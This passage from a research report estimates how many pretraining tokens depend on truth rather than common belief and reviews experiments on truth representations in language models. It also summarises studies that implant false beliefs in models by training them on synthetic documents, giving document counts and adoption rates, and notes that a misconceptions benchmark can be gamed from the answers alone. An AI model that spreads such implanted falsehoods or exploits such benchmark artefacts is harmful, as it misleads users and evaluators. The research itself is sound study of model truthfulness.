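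The improvement in base models is harder to interpret because the scores are consistent with several explanations. Larger models may be better at recognising questions that call for an informed answer. The models may also have seen the test, since *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence that the test has leaked into training data. Newer corpora may also contain more corrections of the same myths.

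A further weakness of the new test is that its correct answers can often be identified without the questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers alone, such as their length and the number of negations. It picked out correct answers with 68.9 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, and with 62.5 percent when the count of negations was removed. Their companion web page reports that 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a small language model that others had trained to choose using only the answers, which reached 83 percent.

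The classifier learned these patterns from the benchmark's own answers, so its score doesn't prove that ordinary models use them. When the benchmark's creators compared the old and new tests, they found no sign that models had exploited a weakness in the old one. But the correct answer to a question about a myth is often "no", so a model can do well by recognising the type of question without knowing the facts. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 questions on which their classifier does little better than chance.

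Even this cleaned version can't supply D or T. The researchers chose the questions because people get them wrong, so the common answer and the verified answer differ far more often in the test than in ordinary text. A model's score doesn't show how often such questions come up in a corpus, or how often authors answer them correctly.

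## A worked estimate with ranges

No one has yet filled in the three columns for a sample of a real corpus, but the document labels, claim counts and error audits are enough for a rough estimate. For each document kind, let w be its share of the corpus's tokens, a the share of its tokens in checkable claims, t the share of those that carry the fact, and d the share of those where the truth and the expected belief differ. Let v be the fraction of these divergences in which the author wrote the true word. Summing over document kinds gives

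fact-sensitive share ≤ Σ w·a·t

divergence share = Σ w·a·t·d

truth-decided share = v × Σ w·a·t·d

The top line is an upper limit because the context already determines some fact-bearing tokens, such as a date given in the page title. It covers only checkable claims, not hedged statements or instructions that depend on facts.

To illustrate the formula with round placeholder numbers, suppose that 60 percent of a corpus consists of documents that make claims, half of their tokens are in claims, and a tenth of those carry the fact. Then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3 percent of all tokens. If the truth and the expected belief differ on 5 percent of these, that leaves 0.15 percent of all tokens, or 22.5 billion in a corpus of 15 trillion.

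### Replacing the placeholders

The values of w come from the cleaned crawl that Wettig and colleagues labelled. Five groups are enough here: encyclopedia-style articles, other mostly factual documents, comment sections and forums, other mixed documents, and documents that mostly don't assert facts.

The best evidence for *a* is Metropolitansky and Larson's finding that 63 percent of sentences in chatbot answers contain a claim. That is a reasonable guide to news reports and essays. The values for the other groups are guesses.

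The values of t come from dividing counts of marked facts by a. In Wikipedia, 11 to 32 percent of tokens are fact-bearing, which is an estimate of a·t. For the other groups, t is set so that the formula roughly reproduces the number of facts that Feldman and colleagues marked in FineWeb-Edu. At three tokens per fact, their count implies that 6.6 percent of FineWeb-Edu's tokens are fact-bearing, and the central values below give 6.4 percent. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because t was chosen to produce it.

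No study has measured d, but we can estimate it roughly from error rates. Suppose that 3 percent of claims are false and that a quarter of those are the mistake a reader would expect, so expected mistakes make up 0.75 percent of claims. If the text states the truth in a quarter of divergences, where the truth differs from what a reader would expect, then these mistakes are the other three quarters, and divergences make up 1 percent of claims. A fact takes about three tokens, but only the first token where the two versions differ should count, so we divide by three to get a d of about 0.3 percent.

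The low value uses half of Wikipedia's 3.3 percent contradiction rate and assumes a reader would expect one in 20 of the false claims. The high value uses the 9 percent error rate implied by Google's 2015 audit, which rests on a single case, and assumes a reader would expect half of the false claims.

The fraction v generally can't exceed one half. The expected answer is the one that people writing such a page give most often, so when the true answer is different, it can at best be as common as the expected mistake. Surprising observations, such as the pupils' lab report, can be exceptions, because there may be no earlier pages from which to judge what such people write.

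| Input | Low (%) | Central (%) | High (%) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **w: share of the corpus's tokens** | | | | |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | Measured |
| Other mostly factual documents | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 | Measured |
| Comment sections and forums | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | Measured |
| Other mixed documents | 46.9 | 46.9 | 46.9 | Measured |
| Mostly not asserting facts | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | Measured |
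| **a: share of those tokens in checkable claims** | | | | |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 80 | 90 | 95 | Assumed |
| Other mostly factual documents | 50 | 65 | 80 | Converted from chatbot answers |
| Comment sections and forums | 15 | 30 | 50 | Assumed |
| Other mixed documents | 25 | 45 | 65 | Assumed |
| Mostly not asserting facts | 2 | 10 | 30 | Assumed |
| **t: share of claim tokens that carry the fact** | | | | |
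| Encyclopedia-style articles | 14 | 22 | 34 | Converted from marked facts |
| All other documents | 5 | 8 | 12 | Converted from marked facts |
| **d: share of those where truth and expected belief differ** | 0.04 | 0.3 | 2 | Assumed, starting from error audits |
| **v: share of divergences that truth wins** | 10 | 25 | 50 | Assumed |

### The result

All the combined figures from here on are this report's own arithmetic on these inputs.

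| Share of all tokens | All inputs low (%) | Central (%) | All inputs high (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-bearing (upper limit on the fact-sensitive share) | 1.7 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Divergence share | 0.0007 | 0.012 | 0.17 |
| Truth-decided share | 0.00007 | 0.003 | 0.08 |

In the central case, about one token in 24 is fact-bearing, one in 8,100 is a divergence, and one in 32,000 is truth-decided. Encyclopedia-style articles supply 17 percent of the fact-bearing tokens but make up less than 4 percent of the text. Blogs, product pages and other mixed documents supply 41 percent because there are so many of them.

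The outer columns are more extreme than a realistic range because they require every input to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel. One can allow for this by measuring how far each input's low or high value moves the result on a logarithmic scale, then taking the square root of the sum of the squared distances. With the fact-bearing share treated as a single input, the truth-decided share then ranges from about one token in 350,000 to one in 3,800.

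*Essential-Web v1.0* describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens. If its mix of documents resembled the smaller crawl's, it would contain around 740 million truth-decided tokens, with a range of roughly 70 million to 6 billion.

The ceiling on v also gives a check that doesn't depend on guessing which mistakes readers expect. There can't be more truth-decided tokens than places where writers make the expected mistake, and there can't be more of those places than false claims. If the fact-bearing share is at its central estimate and 3 percent of claims are false, at most about one token in 2,400 is truth-decided, not counting surprising observations.

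### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. For w, the low case treats product pages as mostly not asserting facts, and the high case treats personal blogs as mostly factual.

| Input changed | Truth-decided tokens, low case | Truth-decided tokens, high case | High case divided by low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1.2 |
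| a | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 24,000 | 2.0 |
| t | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 2.4 |
| v | 1 in 81,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 5 |
| d | 1 in 242,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 50 |

The uncertainty in d is far larger than the rest, because the assumed error rate varies by a factor of about 5.5 and the share of false claims that a reader would expect varies by a factor of ten. Better sorting of web pages would therefore hardly narrow the estimate, and even an accurate error rate would leave most of the uncertainty.

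A more useful study would collect confirmed false claims and ask people who haven't seen them to guess what the author wrote. If they guessed the false version for 25 of 100 claims, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 17 to 34 percent. That would narrow the range from a factor of ten to a factor of two. The claims would have to come from a random sample of the crawl, because errors in Wikipedia are probably more scattered than those on health blogs.

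The range for t also depends on what counts as a fact, and counts for Wikipedia text vary widely. Zhao and colleagues extracted 1.8 facts per 100 tokens. *LMEnt* lists 115 million hyperlinks in its corpus, or 3.2 per 100 tokens. Feldman and colleagues' phrases, which the central estimate uses, come to eight per 100 tokens. Applying the narrowest definition everywhere would cut the fact-bearing share from 4.1 to about 0.9 percent. This would lower the estimate by more than the low value of t does, but by much less than the low value of d does.

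### An encyclopedic and a forum-heavy mixture

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters provide two realistic alternatives to the plain crawl. Encyclopedia-style articles make up 15.2 percent of the tokens that remain after the FineWeb-Edu filter, while comment sections and forums make up 15.0 percent after the DCLM filter.

The table uses central values throughout. The middle column of results applies the same d to every document. The last column uses a d of 0.15 percent in the two mostly factual groups and 0.6 percent everywhere else, on the guess that people repeat more misconceptions in informal writing.

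| Mixture | Fact-bearing tokens (%) | Divergence share, same d everywhere (%) | Divergence share, higher d in informal text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned crawl | 4.1 | 0.012 | 0.0153 |
| Encyclopedic (FineWeb-Edu filter) | 6.4 | 0.019 | 0.0160 |
| Forum-heavy (DCLM filter) | 4.7 | 0.014 | 0.0162 |

If d is the same everywhere, the encyclopedic mixture has the largest divergence share because it has the most fact-bearing tokens. If d is four times as high for informal text as for factual documents, the three mixtures are almost equal, with the forum-heavy one slightly ahead. Filtering for encyclopedic text clearly increases the number of fact-bearing tokens, but we can't tell whether it increases or reduces the number of divergences.

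The forum-heavy mixture has more fact-bearing tokens than the plain crawl because the DCLM filter also nearly doubles the share of encyclopedia-style articles. The gap is larger between corpora that contain only one type of text. Using the central values, 19.8 percent of tokens would be fact-bearing in a corpus of only encyclopedia-style articles, compared with 2.4 percent in a corpus of only forum posts. Forum posts would need a d about eight times that of encyclopedia-style articles to have the same divergence share.

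### From a share of tokens to a share of loss

Training lowers the average loss, so a token's importance depends partly on how hard it is to predict. Wettig and colleagues report a perplexity of 12.1 for their unfiltered crawl, which corresponds to an average loss of 3.6 bits per token. Many tokens have a far lower loss, such as the "in" after "The bridge opened". A year has a loss of seven bits if the model divides its probability evenly among 128 years.

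*SuperBPE* (2025) plots this spread for two models with eight billion parameters, one of which uses a tokenizer that lets a single token cover several words. That model made fewer predictions with very high or very low loss. Its average loss, adjusted for the amount of text per token, was slightly higher, yet it did better on a wide variety of tasks. Changing the tokenizer can therefore alter both the share of tokens and the spread of losses for the same text, and a lower average loss doesn't guarantee a more capable model.

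If every fact-bearing token in the crawl had a loss of seven bits, these tokens, 4.1 percent of the total in the central estimate, would account for about 8 percent of the loss. Knowing the facts may remove much less than that. When Feldman and colleagues supplied facts to their models, the loss on Simple English Wikipedia fell by 0.29 to 0.42 bits per token, or roughly 7 to 11 percent. If about 20 percent of those tokens were fact-bearing, the loss on each fell by 1.4 to 2.1 bits on average. The same reduction on the crawl's fact-bearing tokens would remove about 2 percent of its loss.

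This share also changes during training, even though the text stays the same. Zhao and colleagues tracked the loss on factual answers in a set of invented author profiles. Ordinary training lowered it quickly, which suggests the model was memorizing the answers. When they left those answers out of the training loss, the loss on them stayed high. A fact the model has memorized may therefore account for almost none of the remaining loss.

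The loss on truth-decided tokens depends on how often authors write the true answer. Suppose a quarter of authors do so at a divergence, and a calibrated predictor therefore gives that answer a probability of 0.25. Each truth-decided token then has a loss of two bits. In the central case, these tokens account for about 0.00006 bits per token of text, or one part in 58,000 of the total loss.

The uncertainty in v affects the share of loss much less than the share of tokens, because a rarer true answer adds more loss each time it appears. If v is 10 percent instead of 25, there are two fifths as many truth-decided tokens, but each adds 3.3 bits of loss instead of two, so the total loss on them falls by only about a third. If v is 50 percent, there are twice as many tokens at one bit each, so the total stays the same.

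Knowing the truth would usually remove less than this small part of the loss. To remove all of it, the predictor would also have to know which authors will write the true answer. In the earlier examples, knowing the truth reduced the loss only on new questions. No source gives the share of divergences that are new questions, so the reduction could be anywhere from nearly zero to one part in 58,000 in the central case.

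*Knowledgeless Language Models* trained matched pairs of models, one on ordinary text and the other on text with placeholders instead of names. The difference between their losses would not measure how much of the loss comes from facts, because the models predict different text, and a numbered placeholder can be hard to predict too. A fair comparison would have to measure both models' losses on the same tokens. The placeholder method also left dates and quantities in the text, and missed about 13 percent of the names in a check of 50 documents.

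### Where the estimate can go wrong

Some published figures already combine several inputs, so it is easy to count an input twice. For example, multiplying the 6.6 percent for FineWeb-Edu by the 63 percent of sentences that contain a claim would give 4.2 percent, which is more than a third too low. Testing the formula on a corpus with marked facts would reveal this mistake, because the formula would give a much smaller share than the count. Counting every token of a three-token date as a separate divergence would instead make the result three times too high. There would then be more divergences than claims on which the truth and the expected belief differ.

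The inputs are also correlated. If facts average four tokens instead of three, t rises and d falls, but the divergence share stays the same. Treating t and d as independent therefore makes the range for that share too wide. But a higher v also implies a higher d for the same number of expected mistakes. With v at one half, the assumptions behind the high value of d would give a d of 3 percent instead of 2, and the truth-decided share in the all-high case would rise from 0.08 to about 0.13 percent.

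Multiplying corpus-wide averages causes a different error when the fact-bearing share and d are correlated across kinds of document. Suppose half of a corpus has 20 percent fact-bearing tokens and a d of 0.1 percent, while the other half has 2 percent and a d of 1 percent. Each half has a divergence share of 0.02 percent, so the whole corpus does too. Multiplying the averages, 11 percent and 0.55 percent, gives 0.06 percent, which is three times too high.

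The average d can also be low when one subject has many misconceptions. If facts are equally dense on all pages, and d is 3 percent on health pages and 0.3 percent elsewhere, the average is 0.48 percent. Health pages, which make up 6.5 percent of the tokens, would then contain 41 percent of the divergences. The FineWeb-Edu filter raises health to 14.3 percent of the tokens, which would raise the average to 0.69 percent. The comparison of mixtures above misses this effect because it sorts pages only by format.

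A sign of this problem is a large change in the estimate when a few pages are added to or removed from the sample. Calculating d separately for each subject fixes this. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent, so multiplying a topic's share by a format's share gives the approximate size of most of their 576 combinations. Health blogs, for example, should make up about 6.5 percent of 22.9 percent, or 1.5 percent, of the tokens.

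Duplicated pages can make one author look like many. Hojel and colleagues removed near-copies only within each snapshot of the web, so a page whose wording changes slightly could remain in their corpus up to 101 times. If the page corrects a myth in a passing remark, the same truth-decided token could count 101 times. The same sentence will then recur among the sampled divergences, and counting each distinct sentence only once will lower the estimate.

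## What trained models show about a small share

In the central estimate, about one token in 32,000 is truth-decided, and these tokens may be too few to teach a model the difference between truth and common belief on their own. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, tracking truth can also help a model predict ordinary tokens, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, on a page that has just called the Moon landing a hoax, "flat" is more likely than usual to follow "the Earth is". Burns had already argued that registering how accurate a page has been helps a model predict the rest of it. The *Emergence* paper calculates how much this could improve a model's predictions and tests whether small models learn to do it.

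### What a text's reliability is worth

Each synthetic text contains two statements, and each statement pairs a subject with an attribute, such as "the capital of France" with "Paris". With probability ρ, the text is truthful and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, software picks both at random from A possible attributes.

Take ρ = 0.9 and A = 100, and a model that has memorized the correct attributes. If it ignores the text's reliability, it should give the correct attribute in the second statement a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/100 = 0.901, because a random pick is occasionally right. Each of the other 99 attributes gets 0.001. The expected loss on the second attribute is then

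0.901 × log₂(1/0.901) + 99 × 0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) ≈ 1.12 bits

A model that knew which texts were truthful would have no loss on those and a loss of log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, on the rest:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6.64 ≈ 0.66 bits

Knowing the text's reliability therefore saves about 0.46 bits. As the number of possible answers grows, the saving approaches

H₂(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

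which is 0.47 bits for ρ = 0.9, the same as in the earlier example of a question that one author in ten gets wrong.

The 0.66 bits is a lower bound on the loss, because a model has to infer reliability from the text. In these artificial texts, a wrong attribute in the first statement proves that the text is random, and a correct one leaves only about one chance in 900 that it is. A model that made the best use of this evidence would have a loss of about 0.68 bits. On a real page, one statement is much weaker evidence, since careful authors make mistakes and unreliable authors get many things right.

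The formula also gives a rough ceiling for a web crawl, calculated here from the central estimates. If 3 percent of claims are false and every page is either entirely right or entirely wrong, knowing which pages are wrong would save at most about 0.19 bits per fact. With 4.1 percent of tokens fact-bearing and three tokens per fact, that is 0.0027 bits per token of text, about 40 times the total loss on truth-decided tokens. Real pages mix true and false claims, so the actual saving must be far smaller, but a model could still gain more from tracking reliability than from the truth-decided tokens themselves.

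### Training on text that is almost all true

To test whether models learn this, the researchers trained small transformers on texts with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. During training, they fitted probes to the models' internal activity to see whether it distinguished truthful texts from random ones.

The models memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training. At that stage, they predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even when the first statement was false. After around 7,500 batches, or about a million texts, a probe could suddenly distinguish true statements from false ones. Around the same time, the models became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement, which lowered their loss.

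At ρ = 0.99, about 10,000 of every million texts are random. Raising ρ to 0.999 delayed the separation but didn't prevent it, even though the whole training run would then contain only about 6,400 random texts and the possible saving falls to about 0.011 bits per text. When every text was truthful, the separation never appeared in the fully trainable models.

The researchers traced how the signal arises in a simplified one-layer model, which combines its internal vectors for the subject and the attribute. If the attribute matches the one the model has memorized for that subject, parts of these vectors cancel and leave a shorter result. A later step rescales the result to a standard length, which makes the next prediction sharper. If the attribute doesn't match, less cancels and the prediction stays flatter. The signal reflects whether the text agrees with what the model has memorized.

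The researchers saw the same stages when they trained small transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, again with 99 percent of the examples truthful. But they trained on one type of fact at a time and did not determine whether the signal carries over from one type to another.

These results show that a model can develop a truth-like feature when only one text in 1,000 is false, even though the training text contained almost no truth-decided tokens. A reader would expect the correct attribute in a truthful text and has no reason to expect any particular wrong one in a random text, so the truth and the expected belief don't lead to different predictions. Finding such a feature in a model is therefore no evidence that its corpus had a sizeable truth-decided share.

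### A pretrained model and news articles

The researchers also looked for the pattern in Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, using facts about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the correct word was 4.55 times less probable than after two true ones. Simple probes on the model's middle and last layers separated true from false statements with more than 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers shifted the model's activity in the direction the true statements shared, the correct word tended to become more probable, even after false sentences.

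So this model has a truth-like feature that affects its predictions. The experiment can't show which pretraining text produced the feature, or whether any regular pattern in the prompt would affect the model similarly.

The paper cites the news articles in MAVEN-Fact as evidence that false statements cluster in real text. Annotators labelled 2.1 percent of the events they were certain about as not having happened. In 0.09 percent of pairs of events from the same article, both events had this label, about twice the 0.044 percent expected by chance.

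That reading is doubtful because an article can accurately report that something didn't happen. Denials cluster here, and errors may or may not cluster too.

The clustering is also weak. If an article denies one event, the probability that it denies another rises from 2.1 to about 4.3 percent. The published rates imply that knowing one event's label reduces the uncertainty about another's by about 0.0003 bits. In the invented texts, the same rate of false statements would give a reduction of about 0.15 bits, some 500 times as much. An article contains about 24 labelled events on average, so a model could combine several clues. Clustering may also be stronger between websites than within news articles, but these data can't show whether it is.

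### Authors who are right about many things

Joshi and colleagues proposed an earlier form of the idea, the persona hypothesis, in 2023. On this view, a model can recognise truthful authors only if those authors share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The artificial texts in the later paper had no stylistic clues, so the models could judge a text only by comparing its statements with what they had memorised.

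Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows why the distribution of true statements among authors matters. They used seven invented authors and four symbols. Three authors used all four symbols in the training data, and the other four used only three. In one version, two of the authors who used all four symbols were mostly right about every symbol, and the third was mostly wrong about every symbol. In the other, each of those three authors was mostly right about only two symbols.

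The model reliably generalised truthfulness to the missing symbol only in the version with a consistently truthful group. Without that group, it favoured the false answer even for an author who had been truthful about the other three symbols. Among the authors observed on all four symbols, the one most similar to this author was wrong about the fourth.

True equations were common in both versions, so a large share of true text wasn't enough; the same authors had to be right about different things. Web authors may be much harder to separate this way, because truthful and untruthful authors in the experiment differed far more than one would expect in a corpus where only a few percent of claims are false. The experiment also labelled each equation with its author, whereas a language model usually has to infer who is writing.

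Joshi and colleagues then checked whether the model computed only the answer it was going to output. Probes could recover both answers before the model output either one. For the most truthful new author, they found the true answer in 100 percent of cases and the false one in 79 percent. For the least truthful author, they found the true answer in 93 percent and the false one in 96 percent. Probes for the answers to unrelated operations succeeded in only 24 to 48 percent of cases. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that fit the author.

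If large models do the same, that may be why further training made Alpaca more truthful on unrelated questions, as described earlier. Training on a fifth of the *TruthfulQA* questions helped about as much as training on four fifths. The improvement was less clear on a separate collection of misconceptions, where the share of truthful answers rose from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered that share to 31 percent.

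### Mixing correct and incorrect solutions

Other experiments leave out authorship and control the errors directly. When Krestnikov trained models on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, the models favoured the correct ones if the errors were random, but usually not if the errors followed a consistent false rule. Further runs tested random errors that outnumbered correct solutions, and the table gives the results for models with 86 million parameters. The last column uses Krestnikov's earlier measure. A model that only matched the training frequencies would score the value in the middle column.

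| Errors in the training text | Correct solutions in the mixture (%) | Probability share of the correct solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One random error per problem | 50 | 56.3 |
| Two random errors per problem | 33 | 44.9 |
| Four random errors per problem | 20 | 36.1 |
| One error per problem, from a consistent false rule | 50 | 48.8 |

The figure for one random error is slightly below the 59.0 percent given earlier because these runs used a broader set of problems. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still received 36.1 percent of the probability, almost twice its frequency in the text. Models can therefore favor the correct answer beyond its frequency when it follows a rule and the errors don't. As described earlier, a consistent false rule removed this advantage when it produced as many solutions as the correct rule, and reversed it when it produced most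 of them.

The preference for correct solutions over random errors also depends on model size. On Krestnikov's main corpus, it appeared at 86 million parameters but not at 26 million or below, while on another corpus it appeared starting at 12 million. The smallest models assigned much of their probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training, which makes their preference hard to measure.

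Krestnikov's experiment with learnable patterns of error, described earlier, also included patterns that are harder to learn. When one visible digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, the correct answer's share was 43.4 percent in a model with 474 million parameters. When the wrong answer depended on the sum of two or three digits, the share was about 49 percent, close to an even split.

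A share below 50 percent may only mean that the model was less sure of the correct answer. Even with the easily learned errors, the model gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer that the pattern selected. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov also argued that models favour correct answers more strongly when the false rules take more information to describe, but he withdrew that claim after control experiments failed to support it.

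Random errors resemble the scattered mistakes in Wikipedia, and consistent false rules resemble popular misconceptions. So training can favour the right answer over scattered mistakes even if no token depends on whether a claim is true. When most authors share a mistake, the few who contradict it don't seem to be enough to reverse the model's preference for it, at least in these artificial texts.

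If its sources' errors are scattered, a model can also answer far more questions correctly than any one source could. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. When each expert knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80 percent of questions correctly by always giving its most probable answer. When it instead chose answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

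Training had therefore not moved the probabilities much towards the truth. The correct answer was just more common than any one mistake. Abreu and colleagues point out that frequency doesn't favour the truth when a misconception is widely shared, because the mistake may then be the most common answer. A model can still outperform its sources if people write more about the subjects they know well. In simulations where each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, models reached high accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Neither effect requires truth-decided tokens, so a model's high accuracy is weak evidence of how common those tokens are.

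### What is true and what sounds true

The experiments so far use artificial text or test a finished model. Wen and colleagues followed OLMo3, whose developers have released its training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during pretraining). They compared versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Their test begins with obviously true or obviously false claims, each correctly labeled. "The Renaissance began in Japan", for instance, is labeled "false". The model must then label surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, or common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model could fit the first set of labels by judging whether claims are true or whether they sound true, and only the test claims distinguish these two rules. The test has 287 items for surprising truths and 277 for misconceptions.

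Accuracy jumped up and down between checkpoints during pretraining instead of rising steadily, as if the model were switching between the two rules. The paper shows these changes only in charts, but it gives figures for a similar arithmetic test. In that test, the answers to the example sums run 1, 2, 3, and the model has to solve the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. The larger OLMo3 model scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

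Wen and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the swings. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable over the same period, and the swings remained when the researchers measured probabilities instead of counting right answers. A single further training step hardly changed the results. Averaging five neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings in the arithmetic test but didn't remove them. Apertus, another open model, also showed similar behaviour on the truth test.

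The researchers suggest that the cause is limited capacity. A model learns shallow patterns early, and mechanisms that generalise better have to compete with these patterns for the same parameters. Which of them the model ends up using may then depend on its recent training data. Larger models tended to generalise more often, which fits this explanation, but they had no advantage when models were compared at equal amounts of computation. In a small trial on the arithmetic test, the researchers also steered a model towards either behaviour by choosing the data for further pretraining. They didn't repeat this trial with true and true-sounding claims, so the explanation is still a conjecture for those claims.

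These swings can't come from a change in the truth-decided share, because OLMo3's developers had shuffled the training data, so each stretch of training contained roughly the same mix of text. If the central estimate applied to that mix, the 20 billion tokens between neighbouring checkpoints in the arithmetic example would include around 600,000 truth-decided tokens. If chance differences between such stretches are enough to change which rule a model follows, the overall pressure towards either rule is probably weak. A small share of truth-decided tokens would explain that, but so would a larger share whose tokens each save very little.

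A model that gets this test wrong may still have a representation of truth, because the examples fit both labeling claims by whether they are true and labeling them by how they sound. Good results on one test often didn't carry over to another, so the swings don't appear to come from a single mechanism for truth in general.

Inferring an author can be just as unstable. Another of Wen and colleagues' tests gave the larger OLMo3 model biographical facts about Hitler without his name. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the model identified him about 90 percent of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about his life swung between 20 and 95 percent at neighbouring checkpoints. If models rely on personas to tell truth from error, as Joshi and colleagues suggest, such instability might also affect their truthfulness.

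### Truth or consensus

Most of these results also fit the idea that models track consensus in their training text rather than truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* defines the true attribute as the one that is frequent in training. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would have changed neither the texts nor the trained models. Joshi and colleagues likewise picked the true meanings of their symbols at random.

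Experiments that teach models false claims support this account. *Believe It or Not* reports that models typically adopted a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 artificial documents about it, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on documents about 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief in false facts was 8 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100 and 32 percent with 500.

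A claim's plausibility matters as well as its repetition. In *Believe It or Not*, the most implausible claims took more documents to implant than plausible ones. What a model has learned from other text can therefore make a claim harder to implant, even when every new document supports it. On this account, consensus has to mean agreement with the training text as a whole, not only with the pages about one claim.

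Models may also represent some beliefs separately from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested false statements that people believed in earlier eras. A probe that picked out these beliefs used a direction in the model's internal activity almost at right angles to that of a truth probe, so the two measured largely different things. This is evidence against models having a single feature for whatever anyone has believed. But the truth probe could still be tracking what people believe today, and the paper warns that such probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

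Separating truth from present-day consensus requires questions that most authors get wrong but a model could work out. Krestnikov's mixtures with a majority false rule come close, and the models favored the false rule. But those texts gave the model little other use for the correct rule. In ordinary text, correct multiplication also helps to predict bills, floor areas and bank balances, while a false rule would keep giving wrong predictions. Krestnikov reports that correct solutions did better against a consistent false rule in a variant with chained verification, but he measured this only by comparing pairs of answers.

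None of these experiments varied the share of text that depends on whether its claims are true while keeping the rest the same. Researchers could do this by training models on a corpus in which most authors use a false rule and a few use the correct one. Nothing in the text would show which authors are informed, but other parts of the corpus would depend on the correct rule, as the totals on bills depend on multiplication. Researchers could then reduce the informed authors' share of tokens from one in 100 to one in 100,000 and see when a probe can no longer find the correct answer to a new problem separately from the popular one.
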